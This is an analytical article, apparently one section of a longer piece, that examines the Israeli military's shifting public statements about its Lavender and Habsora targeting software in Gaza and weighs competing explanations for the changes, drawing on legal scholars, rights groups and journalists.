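The IDF denied that Lavender was an AI system of the kind described, and also denied having any such system. The denial can therefore be tested against Colonel Yoav's talk of February 2023 whether or not his tool was Lavender.

The first half of the denial depends on what "identifies" means. It could mean making the final judgement that a person is a lawful target, which is how the IDF uses "identification" in its procedures. On this reading, the talk does not contradict the denial, because Yoav told his audience that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions" and said that intelligence officers reviewed the results.

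"Identifies" could also mean singling people out for an analyst's attention. In that sense, the denial conflicts with Yoav's description of a system that locates dangerous people. According to Human Rights Watch, he presented the tool as being "for finding new terrorists". +972 reports him saying that with the system "we managed to identify" commanders of Hamas missile squads. The first reading fits the IDF's terminology better, and the sentence about analysts that follows the denial supports it. But the IDF was replying to a newspaper, and many of the newspaper's readers would have understood "identifies" in the second, everyday sense.

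The second half of the IDF's denial, that no system "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist", is much harder to reconcile with the talk. A program that ranks people by their resemblance to known militants is estimating whether each person is a militant. That is true even though an analyst decides afterwards, and the IDF denied that any system attempts such a prediction.

The second half of the denial contradicts Yoav's account unless the IDF stopped using the system between February 2023 and April 2024. The denial is in the present tense, so this is possible, but the IDF did not say so, and it would have been a strange time to give up a tool that its own officer had praised for its speed. The IDF could have meant "predict" to refer only to the future, as it does in Schmitt's article, but it wrote "is a terrorist", in the present tense. Yoav's system may only have picked out commanders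 from a pool of known militants, as one press account of the talk implied. The phrase about finding *new* terrorists counts against this, and so do slides obtained by +972, which show the program rating other Palestinians by their similarity to Hamas operatives.

### Narrower answers after April 2024

On 7 April an IDF spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, defended the military's use of Lavender to gather and analyse information about alleged Hamas targets. UPI (2024) still described the program as artificial intelligence software. When asked about the video of Yoav's talk days later, the IDF this time denied only that its AI systems "choose targets". This is consistent with everything Yoav had said, because a program can score and rank people without choosing which of them to attack.

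In December 2024 the IDF told the Washington Post that it was "off the mark" to claim that its use of AI endangered lives. It said that the tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official added that an officer must sign off on every recommendation from the "big data processing" systems. The IDF did not deny what the software did, but defended its results without giving figures. Even if better software made each suggestion more accurate, looser rules could have let more mistakes through, and the Post's sources said that the military had halved the corroboration it required.

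The IDF's longest answer is the web document that it published on 18 June 2024 and last revised on 19 October 2026. The IDF does not list the changes on the page, but at least two elements seem to be older than the revision. The first is the phrase "the international law definition for a lawful target", which the Post quoted in December 2024 from an IDF statement from that summer. The Post applied the phrase to the military's data processing, whereas the current document uses it to describe what every target must satisfy. The second is the denial that the IDF's tools create targets autonomously, which Sylvia had already summarised as the IDF's position in 2025.

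The current web document omits the April claim that no system tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. The IDF instead writes that Lavender "complements existing processes for identifying terror operatives" and distinguishing them from civilians. This gives Lavender a part in deciding who is a militant, although the IDF adds that an analyst may not rely on it alone. The document also describes a smaller role for Habsora than the February 2024 reply did, at least in ACRI's summary of that reply. In the summary, the researcher received a recommendation and decided whether to put the target forward. In the web document, Habsora suggests physical objects that the analyst might research further.

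The IDF also avoids calling either program AI in its own voice, writing instead of "data technologies", "technical tools" and a "database". It uses the term AI only when it repeats the media's claims and when it asks, and denies, whether it uses AI that "independently selects targets". Yet the IDF notes that it had already disclosed its first operational use of Habsora, in 2021, and its officers had called the software artificial intelligence when they described that operation.

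Most of the document rebuts the charge that the programs "autonomously select strike targets". +972 had not made that charge explicitly, though some of its phrasing suggested it, for instance when it blamed thousands of deaths on "the AI program's decisions". Its sources said an officer looked at each name, however briefly, and they complained that this review had become a formality. The IDF comes closest to answering that complaint when it says that neither program may be the sole basis for identifying a target. That is again a rule, and the IDF does not say how it checks that analysts follow it or how often they reject what the software suggests. The document covers only Habsora and Lavender, and does not mention Where's Daddy?

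## Explanations for the change and reactions to it

The IDF says there is "no contradiction" between the software it promoted until November 2023 and the "merely tools" it described afterwards. Others' explanations for the change range from inflated early claims to a deliberate cover-up. Several of these can be true at once, because the wording changed more than once.

### Ordinary software, or an oversold product

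The best evidence for the IDF's view is that from 2021 its officers described software as recommending and people as deciding. Two months before the Lavender report, Tal Mimran and three co-authors similarly described Habsora, in the Lieber Institute's *Beyond the Headlines* (2024), as a decision-support tool whose recommendations commanders may disregard. Elliott (2024) reports in *Expedient or Reckless* that Mimran also says lawyers and commanders sometimes reject targets the software has proposed.

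Schmitt made this argument most fully in Articles of War. He wrote that Habsora and Lavender, if they count as AI at all, are at the low end of sophistication, and that an analyst could do Habsora's work by hand, only more slowly. He thought it arguable that failing to use such programs would sometimes breach the duty to take feasible precautions, because an analyst working without them might miss something already on file.

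This continuity extends to who approves a strike but not to what the IDF said about identifying people, as Mimran's own article shows. Mimran and colleagues wrote that, according to the IDF, AI systems had "successfully identified" Hamas unit commanders in 2021 from a large pool of "potentially threatening individuals". Two months after the article appeared, the IDF denied that any of its AI systems identified militants. The article is not an exact record of the IDF's words, since it places Yoav's 200 targets in the war that began in October 2023, although he had given that figure eight months earlier. But even writers who defended the software had understood the IDF to claim that the software could pick out individuals.

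Another possibility is that the early claims were exaggerated. In his first commentary for RUSI, written before the Lavender report, Noah Sylvia doubted that Habsora could produce finished targets. He thought it even less likely that the military would give a program like this such a broad role in combat, because trust in military AI was still lacking. Commanders would probably want several people to cross-check each result, which would use up some of the time saved.

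*AI targeting in Gaza and beyond*, by the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares, also argues that the technology "does not live up to the hype". It treats the scale of civilian death and destruction as a reason to doubt the software, and says that flaws were already visible in 2021. Given Israel's dense surveillance of Gaza and its stock of guided weapons, Sylvia instead judged that most of the civilian harm from air strikes was intentional and accounted for. The death toll alone does not show whether the software worked, because a commander with accurate information about a target can still accept many civilian deaths.

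Prestige is the best-documented motive for exaggeration. Mimran and colleagues write that Israel uses its technology as part of its "diplomatic toolbox", to establish itself as a leader in international technology governance. Deterrence is also plausible, since Kochavi praised the directorate's AI in the same interview in which he said the IDF was ready to strike Iran. The only evidence for budgets and exports as motives is that officers had programmes to fund and Israeli companies had military technology to sell, which does not show that anyone inflated a claim for either purpose.

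Sylvia himself supplied the strongest reply to the idea that the claims were mostly hype. In RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written nearly nine months into the war, he said that reporting on Lavender had challenged many assumptions about the limited role of such systems. The insiders who described Lavender were not promoting it, yet they said it played a larger role than the IDF's publicity had suggested. Exaggeration could also explain the mismatched production figures, but not why the IDF later denied having a whole category of software.

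### Courts and audiences

By early 2024, a boast about the speed of targeting could be used as evidence in court. South Africa had brought a genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice in late December 2023. The Lieber Institute published *Algorithms of War* (2024), by Omar Yousef Shehabi and Asaf Lubin, on 24 January, while the court was considering South Africa's request that Israel "immediately suspend" its military operations in Gaza. Two days later the court ordered Israel to take steps to prevent genocidal acts, but it did not order a halt to the fighting.

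The Israeli military has good reason to emphasise human judgement, because the rules on distinction, precautions and proportionality all require someone to assess the attack. Mimran and colleagues write that human involvement makes a decision more legitimate and leaves someone accountable for it. A claim to produce 100 targets a day raises doubts about whether anyone could have assessed them all.

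The evidence that legal caution motivated the change is circumstantial. The IDF first defended itself in reply to a formal request from a civil rights group, and its legal branch then declared the use of Habsora lawful. But emphasizing human control also carries a legal risk. *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* (Scharf and Bazzy, 2026) examines how AI tools blur the line between human and machine decisions and so make accountability harder to establish. An army that insists people made every decision gives up that ambiguity. Schmitt adds that a state is responsible for its soldiers' violations even when they exceed their authority. Legal caution therefore explains the emphasis on procedure better than it explains the April denial of any attempt at prediction, which a recording of an officer's public talk appeared to contradict.

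Yagil Levy, a political sociologist at the Open University of Israel, argued in 2026 that different audiences needed different accounts. Inside the military, he argued, the machine's detachment reassured those who took part in the killing, while abroad the IDF stressed human control. The officer B.'s preference for a statistical method over a grieving soldier's judgement closely fits Levy's argument.

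The audiences overlapped in practice. Sariel published his book in English, and the Jerusalem Post reported the 2021 claims to foreign readers. Yoav told Israeli specialists that people made the decisions, and the defensive reply of February 2024 went to an Israeli group. Levy's argument is more convincing about why the military found both messages useful than about which audience heard each message.

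### A concealed practice, or a discredited technology

Critics of the IDF say its denial concealed what its officers were doing. Their best evidence about the software is Yoav's description of a system that ranked people. They can also cite the pace of the bombing as evidence that targets were checked hastily. The Israeli Air Force said it had struck 800 targets in the first 20 hours of its campaign and 3,600 within 100 hours, an average of 36 an hour. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were available to review targets at any one time, and called this estimate generous. On his figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target.

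In a comment under Elliott's article, a former US military lawyer named Cox objected that lawyers need not review every file in a war on this scale, and warned against relying on unnamed sources. Elliott replied that Israel had no troops in Gaza on 8 October who needed urgent air support, and that he found it hard to believe all the targets were active rocket sites. Even if Elliott is right about the haste, it is little evidence about the software, because the IDF had several thousand Gaza targets on file before the war, enough to supply most or all of the 3,600.

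Elliott thought the IDF had correctly described what the tools were designed to do and how targeting was supposed to work, while the insiders described what happened under the pressure of war. He did not conclude that the IDF was lying. Software meant to help analysts had become, in his words, "a validation tool". His explanation could reconcile the two accounts of human review, but it does not resolve the conflict over prediction, because the IDF's claim in April was about what its systems do, regardless of how people use them.

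The last explanation is that the intelligence failure of 7 October 2023 discredited the officers who had championed AI. GRIP (2025), a report by a Belgian peace research institute, describes Sariel as central to the thinking behind the military's adoption of AI. He announced his resignation in September 2024 over his part in the intelligence failure. Mimran and colleagues wrote that the attack also raised "several red flags" about an AI system that helped soldiers watch the border.

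But the military continued to pursue the technology. *The Israeli Military's Use of AI in Gaza* (Sylvia, 2025) cites reporting that Unit 8200 was developing a model similar to ChatGPT, trained on Palestinians' intercepted conversations in Arabic. The failure ended careers, but nothing on record connects it to the wording of the denials.

### Testing the explanations against the dates

The IDF was still advertising its "target factory" on 2 November 2023. By 18 February 2024 it was stressing independent human review, more than six weeks before the Lavender report.

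| Explanation | Promotion on 2 November 2023 | Defensive wording by 18 February 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | Fits | Fits, but the denial of April 2024 does not |
| Early claims were oversold | Fits | Needs a reason for the boasting to stop |
| Legal exposure grew | Fits if the risk still seemed distant | Fits; the court case began in December |
| Audiences needed different accounts | Fits | Fits only partly; the reply went to an Israeli group |
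| The denial conceals a practice | Fits only if concealment began later | Possible, but the reply did not deny prediction |
| 7 October discredited AI's champions | Does not fit | Came seven months before Sariel's resignation |

The explanation based on 7 October fits the dates worst. The IDF published its article praising AI almost four weeks after the attack, by which time it could have dropped the praise. The Lavender report came too late to have caused the first change, although it did prompt the stronger denial in April.

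Rising civilian deaths alone do not explain the change either, since Gaza's Health Ministry had already counted about 9,000 dead by 2 November. Between then and February, the IDF came under scrutiny through +972's investigation of Habsora on 30 November, ACRI's request on 10 December and South Africa's case at the end of that month. The IDF had published the November article on its own initiative, but in February it was answering questions from lawyers. Any organisation would normally change its tone somewhat in that situation, so the dates do not show whether the IDF was acting from fear of a court or practising ordinary public relations.

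Overselling, legal exposure and the needs of different audiences are compatible explanations. Officers could have exaggerated the abilities of a useful program while the claim brought prestige, and the IDF could have dropped the claim once critics began to quote it. The view that nothing changed fits February, when the IDF mainly restated the human role it had described in 2021. Concealment is a serious possibility only from April, when the IDF denied using prediction, and it could have had a legal motive.

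### Governments, the UN and doubts about the denial

On 4 April 2024, the day after the Lavender report, White House spokesman John Kirby told CNN that the United States was looking into it, without endorsing either account. In GZERO Media's interview *What Israel's use of AI in Gaza revealed* (2026), the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson said unnamed US officials had told her that they saw no violation of the law of war in Israel's approach, though they thought the country was "leaning in towards autonomous processes". The officials thus accepted that the conduct was lawful, but not that the software's role was minor. Manson, the source for their view, also drew on +972's work.

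UN Secretary-General António Guterres said on 5 April that he was deeply troubled by the reports, and that no part of a life-and-death decision should be left to algorithms. Ten days later, a group of independent UN human rights experts said that if the reports were true, the use of AI, together with weaker human checks, was linked to the destruction of homes in Gaza. Neither Guterres nor the experts had tested the IDF's denial against other evidence.

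In its September 2024 analysis, which drew on Yoav's talk, Human Rights Watch objected to the guesswork behind scoring people. That objection would stand even if an analyst reviewed every name. The organisation developed the point in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026), arguing that decision support can degrade the judgement it is meant to help. People may defer to a machine's output, fail to see how the machine reached it, or treat a probability as a legal assessment.

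### Critics who thought the denial beside the point

Many specialists in the law of war had concerns that did not depend on whether Lavender was a "system" or a "database". Klaudia Klonowska, who surveyed their responses in the Lieber Institute's *AI-Based Targeting in Gaza* (2024), found that a common concern was how little time people had to deliberate. She noted that the IDF had not disclosed how long its reviews took. Some experts asked whether people had met their legal duties, with or without AI. Others asked whether the software made those duties harder to meet, for instance by producing recommendations faster than anyone could examine them.

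Errors can also build up before an analyst sees anything. Klonowska cited a warning from two of these experts that a small flaw in one program's output can skew a second program, which then feeds a third. She added that most commentators had overlooked the engineers. People decide whose data to label "Hamas operative" when training a model and whether 90 per cent accuracy is good enough. These decisions affect who ends up on a list, but the IDF's account of human control deals with the analysts and commanders who come later.

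Sylvia's assessment moved in the same direction. In his first commentary he had written that military lawyers must sign off on every target. In the second he thought it unlikely that a lawyer had rigorously examined every strike, given how many there were, and said legal advice might have amounted to ticking "yes" or "no" against a permitted number of deaths. He noted that the United States had also used fixed casualty thresholds in Iraq and Afghanistan, though the IDF appeared to tolerate far more civilian deaths than Western militaries did. He also wrote that even if the IDF's tools only found correlations in intelligence, analysts would need to know how reliable those correlations were. He concluded that the IDF had used AI to expand and speed up targeting rather than to refine it, and he blamed the resulting failures on human choices.

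Schmitt thought some of this criticism went too far. He argued that the reported 20-second check was only one step in a longer process, and that some targets, such as a rocket launcher, take little time to verify. He also expected many officers to distrust a machine and rely too heavily on their own experience. But he called reports that analysts accepted whatever the software produced "especially troubling". He and the critics disagreed less about the law than about how often analysts had failed to check the software's output, which he did not know first-hand.

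Inside Israel, ACRI and journalists at +972 and Local Call pressed the military for answers, but they do not represent Israeli opinion as a whole. Sylvia described intense public pressure to protect conscripts, which favoured air strikes over ground raids even when the strikes would kill more civilians. A public with that priority would have had less reason than foreign critics to object to fast targeting.

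### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Later writing has not settled the dispute. An article in the winter 2026 issue of *JUSTICE*, the journal of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, restates the defence that systems like Habsora support human judgement and that commanders keep the final authority. It says the IDF uses procedural safeguards and promotes a critical attitude towards the software, but concedes that a system that cannot explain its output might hinder investigations of possible violations. The IDF's assurance that researchers can see the information behind a recommendation only partly addresses this problem, because an investigator may also need to know how the program weighed that information.

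Downey (2025) argues in *The alibi of AI* that the military's use of AI helps to excuse governments that choose to wage endless wars. If he is right, and people remain in charge as the IDF insists, then critics who blame the software for the killing also play down those people's responsibility.

Ben Daniel puts the responsibility on both in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an essay +972 published on 30 November 2026. He cites a Yedioth Ahronoth report on a cabinet discussion some 48 hours into the war. According to the report, the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, said the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000. When Halevi answered that the army did not have that many approved targets, Netanyahu reportedly said, "I don't care about targets", and told him to bring down buildings.

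Ben Daniel argues that AI let the army meet that demand while following its procedures, which still required an approved target for each strike. He says software allowed the army to present mass bombardment as thousands of separate decisions, each of which looked legally defensible. He accepts that a person approved each one, but objects that when approval takes seconds, it shows very little about who is being killed or why. He also objects that the laws of war are applied to attacks one at a time, and so don't account for the bombardment as a whole.

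His claim that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI goes further than his evidence. The IDF said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November 2023, but nobody outside the military knows how many of those came from software, from the existing target bank or from troops in the field. His narrower point about approval does not depend on that breakdown, and it would hold even if the IDF's denial were entirely true.
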